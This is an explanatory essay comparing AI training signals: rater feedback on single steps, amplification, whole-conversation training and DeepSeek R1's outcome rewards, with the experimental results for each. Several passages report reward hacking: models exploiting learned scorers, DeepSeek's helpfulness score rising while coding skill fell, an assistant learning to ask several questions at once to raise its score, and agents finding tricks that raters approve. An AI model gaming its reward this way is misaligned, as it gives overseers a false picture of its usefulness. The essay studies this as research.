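If the rater's mistakes are random, the model ends up writing good answers far more often than the rater could. If the rater finds one kind of bad answer persuasive, the first round of training removes the other bad answers, and the persuasive ones then gradually replace the good ones. The rater's accuracy before training can be the same in both cases.

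Judging also tends to be easiest when the work is finished. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits. But a rater may have to solve most of a hard sudoku to judge whether the first digit entered is correct. One-step training with small steps requires this harder kind of judgment, which is another reason to use the largest step that people can evaluate reliably.

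The advantage can disappear even for a complete proposal if its value depends on the result of an experiment. The specialists only had to judge research ideas, not produce them, and they still did no better than chance at picking the more successful one.

### Giving the rater AI help

A rater can take time to judge and can get help. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose whichever action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. The overseer could think through a sample of actions during training, and the agent would learn to predict its ratings. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a rating could come from a prediction market or a research project, even if that takes far too long for everyday use.

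Amplification lets the agent help its own overseer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. The method builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. A person breaks a question into parts, copies of the current model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it better at helping with the next, harder question.

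A rater judging the first design decision in a software project might ask which later components depend on it, what would happen with ten times as many users, and how hard it would be to reverse. Each answer is easier to check than the overall decision. The rater can then give a better-informed rating without waiting to see how the project turns out.

The same structure appears in AlphaGo Zero, where the network helps the search find better moves and then trains on the search's results. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) makes this connection and suggests testing ideas for amplification within AlphaGo Zero's design. But unlike amplification, AlphaGo Zero gets a reliable correction at the end of every game. If a judgment depends on eight answers and each is independently right 95% of the time, all eight are right only 66% of the time. Without outcomes to check against, the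 next model can learn from judgments that contain those errors.

Shah gave this answer when Ngo asked how anyone could supervise an agent to a superhuman level in a game like Go without relying on outcomes. Shah expected the person and the AI helpers together to be more capable than the agent, so the agent could be superhuman and still less capable than its overseer. The overseer would be too slow to use directly, so training a fast agent would be worthwhile. The agent could find strategies that no person had thought of, provided the assisted overseer could have found them too.

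Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, argued that the agent could learn to copy the assisted overseer's answers, so nobody would have to predict the consequences of the agent's own actions. Ngo accepted that this could work in principle but doubted that it would compete with other methods.

Models that had learned from the results of past research were much better than specialists at predicting which new ideas would succeed, and a rater could use their forecasts. But a better forecaster can also predict success for the wrong reasons. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in a prediction market might notice a trick that would earn the agent a high reward, and raise their forecast. The rater would then unknowingly approve the trick.

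### Strategies that still look like mistakes

One-step training can reinforce a new strategy if the rater can recognise that it is good. A mathematician can approve a new proof by checking each line, and an engineer can recognise an elegant design they would never have thought of.

An agent trained this way has trouble learning to take a first step that every rater considers a mistake but that works for reasons nobody has yet discovered. Suppose an agent that designs drugs proposes a compound that every chemist and every forecasting model predicts will be useless. If the compound works in the laboratory, outcome training reinforces the choices that led to it, but one-step training has already penalized those choices because the raters expected them to fail.

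The agent might still find such a strategy by luck, if each step happens to look good to the rater for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues note that a short-sighted agent can sometimes do well in the long run this way. The agent might also apply what it learned from good ratings to situations that its raters misjudge. Shah acknowledged that anyone who wants an agent more capable than its overseer is relying on this kind of generalisation, and didn't expect one-step training to be much better, if at all, at it than outcome training.

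The size of the loss depends on how often the best strategies look like mistakes. Go has other examples besides Move 37. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. People have studied Go for thousands of years, so fields with less accumulated knowledge could contain more such surprises. But an agent can also easily play millions of games of Go, each with a definite result, and few real tasks give outcome training such a good chance of finding these strategies.

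Raters can learn from these discoveries. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero's new strategies changed how people play chess and Go, so a professional today might approve of moves that looked like blunders in 2016. An agent trained on that professional's ratings could learn those moves without seeing the result of a game, but someone would still have had to discover them from outcomes first.

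## How do assistants trained reply by reply compare with ones trained on whole conversations?

In most direct comparisons, an assistant trained on whole conversations does better than a similar one trained reply by reply, though the advantage often appears only after the first turn. It can be small when both assistants practise on the same kind of conversation. Nearly all the evidence comes from small models talking to simulated users, and the judge of a single reply was told to consider the rest of the conversation in only one of these experiments.

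### How much accuracy models lose over several turns

People often leave important details out of their first message to an assistant. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when those details arrive later. They took instructions from existing tests for six kinds of task, including coding and database queries, and split each one into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In a puzzle about making snowballs, for example, the user starts with the question and later mentions the hourly rate, the target number and the melting.

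Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. In pieces, their best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much larger. The models often guessed missing details and answered too early, then kept relying on that first answer even after the user supplied those details.

Newer models still tend to score lower after the first turn. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' follow-up questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Neither comparison isolates the effect of conversation. Patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their first ones, and the judge in *ToolTurns* wasn't shown the results of earlier tool calls,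 so it may have marked models down for reusing correct information from those results.

A drop in accuracy over a conversation also doesn't show that reply-by-reply training caused it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models have the ability but misread what users mean. They reduced the drop by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as clear instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents and found at least one that kept nearly all its single-turn performance. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models that had lost at least 31% of their performance on mathematics problems split across several messages recovered 75% to 100% of that loss after further training. To find out whether rewarding whole conversations instead of single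 replies makes a difference, researchers have to train the same model both ways.

### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. To score a reply, they had another language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. The simulated user knew what it wanted but was told to be vague at first. They repeated this three times for each reply and averaged the results:

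reward for a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

Task success compares the conversation's final product with a known good answer. The length penalty rises with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The method is hindsight simulation, as in the shopping experiment, but it simulates the next few turns of conversation instead of a purchase.

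The model was trained to write a document the user has in mind, write code and solve difficult mathematics problems. The table gives the results for one version of the trained model.

| | Document score | Code that passes tests | Mathematics answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| **Original model, instructed to ask questions** | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| **Model trained with simulated conversations** | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

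The document score measures how closely the wording matches a real article. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% over the instructed model, which sounds larger than the underlying gains of 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Interactivity on the document task rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, but the reward included a rating of interactivity, so a large rise is unsurprising.

Both comparison models in the table skipped this extra training, so the table shows that the training helped, but not that looking ahead was the reason. A separate experiment on document writing gives better evidence, because Wu and colleagues trained the same model with different rewards. Three of the rewards were immediate: a language model's rating of the reply's helpfulness, task success alone, and task success combined with length and interactivity. The others applied the combined score after one, two or three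 simulated turns.

Training with simulated turns produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than training with any of the immediate rewards. Longer simulations generally helped, but Wu and colleagues settled on two turns to limit computation. The fairest comparison is between training on the combined score with and without simulated turns, because the two differ only in how much of the future conversation is scored.

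One coding request shows how the rewards differ. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, including steps the user didn't ask for, such as removing common words. The other first asks about the user's preferences. The immediate code got the higher helpfulness rating. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored slightly higher on the combined immediate score, and much higher when two or three more turns were simulated, because by then the user's answers had led to working code.

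Immediate task success is a poor stand-in for human feedback because it gives no credit for asking a question, however useful. A rater with foresight could have preferred the question without a simulation, as a good rater would have in the restaurant example. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simulating what follows a reply works better than scoring the reply as it stands, but weak evidence about how simulation compares with a person's forecast.

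Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants in the table. People using the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those using the original. Ratings of the original model fell as conversations went on, while ratings of the trained one rose. Training with simulated users therefore helped real users. But nobody in the study used a model trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from taking later turns into account.

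The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### Judging one reply or the whole lesson

An earlier experiment did include a judge that looked ahead. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to teach a simulated student. The teacher had to discover during the lesson how the student liked to learn, for example that the student preferred class discussions and became anxious during a lecture. Google's Gemini Ultra model took the place of human raters.

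In reply-by-reply training, the judge compared two possible replies at the same point in a lesson and was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation. In whole-conversation training, the judge compared two complete lessons, and the algorithm passed the preference back to every reply. Both teachers learned through RLHF. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first teacher's lessons to the second's.

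| Comparison | 770-million-parameter teacher | 3-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply by reply against no RLHF** | 79% | 71% |
| **Whole conversations against no RLHF** | 84% | 90% |
| **Whole conversations against reply by reply** | 55% | 82% |

Both models learned a good deal from immediate judgments made with foresight, but they learned more from whole conversations. The advantage was small for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. The comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it can't establish that the advantage grows with size.

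Shani and colleagues also tried helping the reply-by-reply judge by playing out the rest of the lesson after each of the two replies and letting the judge compare the endings. This didn't bring reply-by-reply training closer to whole-conversation training, which suggests that poor foresight wasn't the whole problem. With a smaller model judging the final lessons, the teacher trained on endings won 48.5% of comparisons with the teacher trained on the judge's forecasts, and whole-conversation training beat both about 60% of the time.

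Shani and colleagues suggest that the value of a reply changes as the teacher learns, just as it did for the restaurant assistant that hadn't yet learned to use the user's answers. Preferences collected before training can't reflect this. They also point out that comparing two replies from the same point in a lesson doesn't show whether another route would have been better. If they are right, part of the loss came from using old judgments and would have remained even if the judge had perfectly predicted how the original teacher's lessons would end.

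The paper's own algorithm, which uses preferences directly without converting them into reward scores, did even better. With the smaller teacher, it beat reply-by-reply RLHF 72% of the time. But it changes the learning method as well as how much of the conversation the feedback covers, so comparing the two RLHF teachers is the fairer test.

None of these teachers was necessarily better at helping students learn. The judge's instructions defined a good lesson by qualities such as clear explanations and active participation, regardless of whether the student understood the topic. The calculus professors' results showed that people's approval of a lesson can be a poor guide to what students learn from it.

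### Looking ahead and practising on one's own conversations

Reply-by-reply training often uses recorded conversations, so the assistant learns to continue conversations that another model began. In use, it has to continue its own. If it handles the second turn differently from the model in the recordings, the conversation may be unlike any it has practised by the fourth turn. This mismatch, called covariate shift, can make reply-by-reply training look worse for a reason unrelated to whether the reward covers one reply or the whole conversation.

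Gao and colleagues addressed both problems with their method, REFUEL. Llama-3-8B, as the assistant, has a conversation of up to five turns with a larger model that plays the user. REFUEL then returns to a randomly chosen turn, has the assistant write a different reply, and regenerates the rest of the conversation. A reward model scores both conversations. Because they are identical up to that turn, the difference in their scores estimates how much better one reply was than the other.

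The assistant then learns to favour the better reply according to

ln(new odds / old odds) = η × (score after first reply − score after second reply)

The odds are the probability of the first reply divided by the probability of the second, and η controls the size of the change. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and η is 1, the target change multiplies the odds by e^0.3, or about 1.35. The method doesn't need a separate value function.

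Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with versions that changed how much of the conversation the reward covered, where the conversations came from, or both. All four versions use the same kind of update. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant to the original, averaged over turns one to five.

| | Reward for the last reply only | Reward for the rest of the conversation |
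|---|---|---|
| **Recorded conversations** | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| **The assistant's own conversations** | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Extending the reward and practising on the assistant's own conversations each raised the win rate by 2.4 to 2.7 points. A developer who compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells might credit the whole gain of about five points to extending the reward, when about half came from the practice. These differences are small for a test with 500 prompts, since the standard error of a win rate at any one turn is about two points.

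The effect of practice is clearer in the later turns. When the assistant was trained on recorded conversations, with a reward for the last reply only, its win rate fell from 60.0% on the first turn to 48.4% on the fifth. When it practised on its own conversations with the same reward, its win rate on the fifth turn was 57.8%, almost as high as REFUEL's 58.6%. REFUEL led this version by nearly five points on both the third and fourth turns.

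In another test, the user's questions came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the assistant replied. REFUEL again did better than training on the last reply of the assistant's own conversations, with win rates of 82.8% against 80.2% on one dataset and 79.6% against 73.4% on the other. But when the assistant was trained on recorded conversations, extending the reward to later turns lowered the win rate on the second dataset from 70.4% to 34.4%. Training for later results can evidently do serious harm when the training conversations differ from those the assistant would have itself.

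### Repeating a wrong answer

Practice also matters when an assistant has to correct itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, allowing one attempt per problem. Afterwards, they told the model to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times, it gave the same answer every time.

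Training that rewards a correct first answer tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few answers. If a model ignores what the user says and gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, it will give the same answer five times in a row 59% of the time. If it gives each answer half the time, this happens only 6% of the time. Other models also gave fewer distinct answers after reinforcement learning. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7%.

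Liu and colleagues then trained the model with up to five attempts per problem. Its input included its earlier answers and the request to try again, and its reward was lower if it succeeded on a later attempt or repeated itself. It solved 88.5% of problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-attempt training. Four other small models also improved on the same kind of problem, by 5.5 to 10.9 points.

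This gain may have causes other than passing reward back to earlier attempts. A model could also learn to change a wrong answer from one-step training, if each example began with a failed attempt and only the next attempt earned reward. Single-attempt training never starts from a failed attempt. The five-attempt training also penalized repetition, which the single-attempt training did not. The model was told "try again" only after a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would stand by a correct answer that a user wrongly doubted.

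### Turn-level rewards in 2026

Newer methods often reward each reply individually but also use information from the rest of the conversation. For each reply, *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support conversations, adds an immediate reward to a measure of how the rest of the conversation went. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains sales agents with a reward for the whole session and separate, simple rules for the repetition, length and tone of each reply.

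Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, derive the rewards for individual replies from the outcome alone. They train a second copy of the assistant to distinguish successful conversations from unsuccessful ones. Each reply gets a score according to how much more probable it is under this copy than under a fixed reference model. In the more successful version of the method, the reply then gets a share of the outcome:

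reward for a reply = outcome × e^score / sum of e^score over all replies

If the outcome is 0.8 and three replies have scores of 2, 1 and 0, they get rewards of about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. (The formula leaves out an adjustable setting that makes the shares more or less equal.)

In simulated medical consultations, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.2, compared with 65.1 when every reply got the same credit. A language model graded the diagnosis and recommendation together. The share of correct answers in mathematics tutoring rose from 29.1% to 32.5%, and the document-writing score rose from 37.4 to 44.8. The models on both sides learned from outcomes, so these comparisons test how to divide credit for an outcome among replies.

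Two of the three learning methods that Wang and colleagues used resemble one-step training, in that each reward reinforces only the reply it was given for. But the reward is hindsight feedback, so the incentive to manipulate the final score remains.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) removed details from real users' requests and tested whether assistants would ask for them. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in fewer than 11% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, asked in 2% of the vaguest cases. Instructing it to ask raised this to 47%, so the model already had some ability to ask questions that it wasn't using.

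Zhang and colleagues then trained the 27-billion-parameter model on questions written by a stronger model. The immediate reward counted the missing details that a question uncovered in the simulated user's next message. The lookahead reward estimated how good the final answer would be, with a deduction for longer conversations. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for how well the final answers covered what the user wanted without adding unsupported assumptions.

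| Training | Goal unclear, details given | Goal unclear, details missing |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| **Immediate reward only** | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| **Lookahead reward only** | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| **Both** | 0.64 | 0.67 |

On the first kind of request, the immediate reward alone produced 60% of the improvement achieved with both the immediate and lookahead rewards. On the second, it produced 76%. So a reward that extends only as far as the user's next message can teach much of this skill.

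Some of the improvement probably came from the examples rather than from either reward. The stronger model had access to the missing details when it wrote the questions, and the training method teaches the assistant to imitate even the lower-scoring questions to some extent. The immediate reward also had an advantage over a human rater, because it was calculated after the user's reply, using a list of what the user had left out. A person who rates a question before the user answers has to guess how much the question will uncover.

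Zhang and colleagues add that their simulated user always cooperates when a question is relevant, so the gains are probably an upper limit. Real users may refuse to answer, give only part of the information or change their minds. Simulated users also don't get tired of questions unless they are designed to, so an assistant trained on simulated conversations could learn to ask more questions than people will accept.

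Training on whole conversations also doesn't correct a faulty reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scored every reply in a simulated conversation, and training used the average score. The assistant learned some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, such as asking several questions at once. An assistant that asks more questions after whole-conversation training may be helping its users more, or it may have learned that questions raise its score.

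## How much have models gained from outcome rewards over preference training?

Models have gained a great deal in mathematics and contest programming, and less where no program can check the answer. The best-documented case is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard school mathematics contest, while a more conventional assistant built from the same base model solved 39.2%. But R1's reward covered one reply at a time, so its success is better evidence for the value of reliable checks than for the value of passing reward back across many turns.

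### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict the text of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on it. The simpler one, R1-Zero, went straight into reinforcement learning, with no example solutions and no human ratings. It received problems in mathematics, programming and logic, wrote out its reasoning, and gave an answer. Its reward was

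reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy part was a verifiable reward, and the format part checked that the reasoning was between the required markers. The quality of the reasoning didn't affect the reward.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using GRPO, with 16 attempts at each problem and 32 problems in each update, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had rewarded the model for checking its work. Presumably checking became more common because attempts that included it reached the right answer more often.

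R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in stages. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and then with outcome rewards. Next, it started again from the original V3-Base and trained that model to imitate about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 reasoning samples from the outcome-trained model, filtered for correctness. Finally, it ran more reinforcement learning, combining rewards for checked answers with scores from reward models for helpfulness and safety.

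The table shows the scores after each stage. Codeforces is a programming contest site with a chess-style rating. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a language model judges replies to open-ended requests.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A few thousand examples** | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| **Outcome training** | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
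| **Restart with 800,000 examples** | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| **Checked answers and preference scores** | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Outcome training added 15 points on AIME and did little for the open-ended tests. The last stage added less than two points on AIME but 25 on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard. Each kind of reward seems to have improved mainly what it measured. The open-ended gains may be overstated, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on another language model's judgments, collected with ArenaHard's prompt format. Still, a week after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous replies.

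Surprisingly, the model in the third row reached 78.1% on AIME purely by imitation. DeepSeek found the same with a smaller base model of 32 billion parameters, which scored 47.0% after its own outcome training and 72.6% after imitating R1's solutions. So once one model has learned from outcomes, others can acquire much of its skill without receiving outcome rewards.

### Two assistants from one base model

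DeepSeek's conventional assistant, V3, shares its base model with R1-Zero and R1, which makes the three worth comparing.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024** | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| **Codeforces rating** | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| **Graduate-level science questions (GPQA)** | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| **Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified)** | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
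| **Code editing in several languages (Aider)** | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| **Following format instructions (IFEval)** | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| **Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval)** | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero easily beat V3 on problems with short, checkable answers but did much worse at following instructions and handling open-ended requests. V3-Base scored 58.6% on the instruction test before outcome training, so training on outcomes alone seems to have made the model worse at following instructions.

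The mathematics gain doesn't come only from memorizing old contest problems. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1's training, V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers out of 15 and R1 averaged 11.3.

V3 is a poor proxy for a model trained only on preferences, however. Its reinforcement learning mixed rule-based rewards with learned ones, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds that V3 had already learned from the output of an R1-series model. Both facts suggest that the gap between V3 and R1 understates what checked rewards contribute in mathematics. But R1 also had its own imitation data and several more rounds of training, which could account for some of its lead.

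A smaller experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* avoids one of these problems by starting from Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before the first reasoning models, so it couldn't have learned from their outputs. The instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% on the 2024 AIME and 4.6% on the 2025 one. DeepSeek's version, trained from the same starting point with about 10,000 updates on outcome rewards, scored 22.3% and 18.1%. The result favors outcome rewards, but the two versions also differed in data and amount of training.

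### Why DeepSeek dropped rewards for individual steps

DeepSeek also tried process reward models, the kind of step checker that OpenAI and DeepMind trained on human labels, but gave them up for three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit a learned scorer, so the developer has to retrain the scorer, which takes extra resources.

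The company still found these scorers good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but said their benefits in large-scale training were limited compared with the extra computation. It bases this on experience, without giving scores, and warns that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. Setlur and colleagues, who did publish scores, found that adding progress rewards to an outcome reward made training much more efficient.

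The difficulty of defining a step is the only one of the three reasons that goes away for agents, because each tool call or message is a natural step. The other two apply to any one-step training that uses a learned model in place of a human rater.

DeepSeek was also unsuccessful with AlphaGo's combination of search and a value function. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the value function was hard to train well enough to guide each step. Because these finer methods failed in practice, DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which gives every token in a response equal credit.

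### Source, reach and compute

Comparisons between outcome-trained and preference-trained models usually change three things at once.

One difference is where the reward comes from. A checker's score doesn't depend on how confident or friendly a solution sounds, while the score from a reward model trained on preferences may. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports the view that people's reading preferences are an imperfect training target because they are subjective, whereas math and code have answers that can be verified.

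The capability lost to one-step training depends on how much of a conversation each reward covers. In this respect R1-Zero hardly differs from an ordinary assistant, since both get one reward per reply. R1-Zero's replies could be much longer, up to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536, so each reward covered more reasoning, but still only one turn. Even the 800,000 examples used to train R1 averaged 1.0 rounds of conversation, which DeepSeek says may limit the model in longer exchanges.

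If a step is a whole reply, R1-Zero's training was already one-step training. A person with an answer key could have supplied the same accuracy rewards, one reply at a time, without any foresight. Using steps that long therefore gives up none of R1-Zero's gain. Rating every line of reasoning separately, however, would mean giving up the method that worked and relying on the one that DeepSeek dropped.

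Compute also differs, both in training and in use. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. Unlike a learned score, a reliable check can withstand millions of attempts. Equal training budgets would therefore hide a real advantage of checks, although that advantage comes from the source of the reward, not the horizon.

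R1 also writes far more when answering. On 366 contest problems from 2024, it solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Giving GPT-4o more attempts doesn't close the gap. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised its score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 had learned to use the extra length, for example by revisiting a failed approach, while independent attempts can't build on one another.

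### New ability or better odds?

A model that scores higher after outcome training may have learned something new, or it may have only become more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish between the two using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right.

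Suppose a test has two problems. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average for one try | Average for 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| **After outcome training** | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has quadrupled the score that most people would look at, but the trained model can no longer solve a problem that the base model could solve given enough attempts.

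Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher on one try, but in mathematics their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the one-try score from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve, as it had for DeepSeek's smaller models.

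One reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers, since a model with hundreds of tries at a numerical answer may reach it through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) required the reasoning to be right as well, and found that outcome training then helped at every number of tries. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it solved in one set of school mathematics. They found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them, though this is a small sample of fairly easy problems. Luck is a less likely explanation for their programming results, because guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.

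*The Invisible Leash* (2025) mostly agrees with Yue and colleagues, finding that current outcome training mainly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. It also reports the opposing view that this happens only in fields where the base model was already well trained, and that outcome training can add a lot in other fields.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, which are the ones just beyond its range. Some outside structure has to make the reward informative first, the paper argues, and a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can then help the model solve harder problems. Ratings of intermediate steps could also provide this structure.

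The largest model in Yue and colleagues' experiments had about a twentieth of R1-Zero's parameters, and they leave open whether much more training would take a model past its base model. Size does seem to matter, since DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement on AIME from its early 7- and 16-billion-parameter models but large gains from bigger ones. But DeepSeek's explanation is partly in line with Yue and colleagues. V3-Base had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out.

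How much one-step training would lose depends partly on what outcome training does. If it mostly strengthens good behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, a rater only has to recognise that behaviour when it appears. If it produces new strategies, the rater has to see the merit of something unfamiliar, as with Move 37. The 2025 experiments are closer to the first case, but greater reliability can still improve results a great deal. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 0.5% of its attempts, and one that gets each right 99% of the time completes it in 61%.

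### Software, agents and paid projects

R1 improved much less at repairing real software than at contest programming. Its score on SWE-bench Verified was seven points above V3's, while its Codeforces rating was almost 900 points higher. DeepSeek explains that it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because long evaluations slow the whole process. It tested these repairs with a fixed procedure in which the model doesn't choose its own sequence of actions, so the seven-point gain is weak evidence about long-running agents.

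Outcome training can help agents a lot. In Yang and colleagues' household text game, GRPO more than tripled a small model's success rate, using a reward that credited actions taken many turns earlier. But the model had never practised the game before this training, so any sensible training on it, including one-step training on good ratings, would probably have produced some of that gain.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's new model at its high-effort setting.

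Outcome rewards can't explain all of that rise, because the two figures belong to different systems, and developers also changed pre-training, tools and the amount of computation over those 13 months. Even a full account of the training would leave the reward horizon unclear, since a developer can reward an agent for a finished project, for each file it delivers, or for both.

### Tasks without an answer key

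In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening split between tasks with checkable results and open-ended ones. They point out that most measures of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, where progress has been rapid. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results. TasteVal, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than leading experts, is consistent with this split because every task had a score to improve.

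The Remote Labor Index complicates the split. No test suite can determine whether an architectural drawing or an animation is as good as a professional's, so people have to judge, yet agents still improved quickly. One possible reason is that a client's brief states what to deliver, while a researcher has to decide what is worth finding out. Evaluators can also judge a drawing by looking at it, whereas the value of a research paper depends on whether its claims are correct and whether anyone needed them.

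Where there is no answer key, a developer can use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. Suppose a model writes a report on flood defences for a town council. The rubric gives three points for using the river's actual flood records, two for comparing the cost of at least two options, and one for stating the main uncertainty. If a language model acting as grader finds the first and last but no comparison of costs, the reward is

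(3 + 1) / 6 = 0.67

The grader answers several narrow questions instead of a vague one about quality, which should make its mistakes smaller and easier to find. But it is still a learned judge. DeepSeek found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a reference answer, but that this ability didn't generalise well to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective.

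R1's last training stage suggests that learned judgments can improve a model substantially without an answer key. The stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points, and DeepSeek used preference scores for only 400 of its updates. DeepSeek stopped at 400 to avoid reward hacking, which suggests a limit to this kind of training. A rubric might allow longer training before reward hacking occurs, if its criteria are hard to satisfy without doing good work.

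Rubrics can also miss much of what makes one piece of work better than another. Anthropic lists two results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work: the percentage of a rubric each model satisfied and an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons. Two models satisfied nearly the same share of the rubric, 61.8% and 61.2%, but their Elo ratings were 1611 and 1800. By the usual Elo formula, the second model's work would win about 75% of comparisons with the first's, so the comparisons reflected something the rubric left out.

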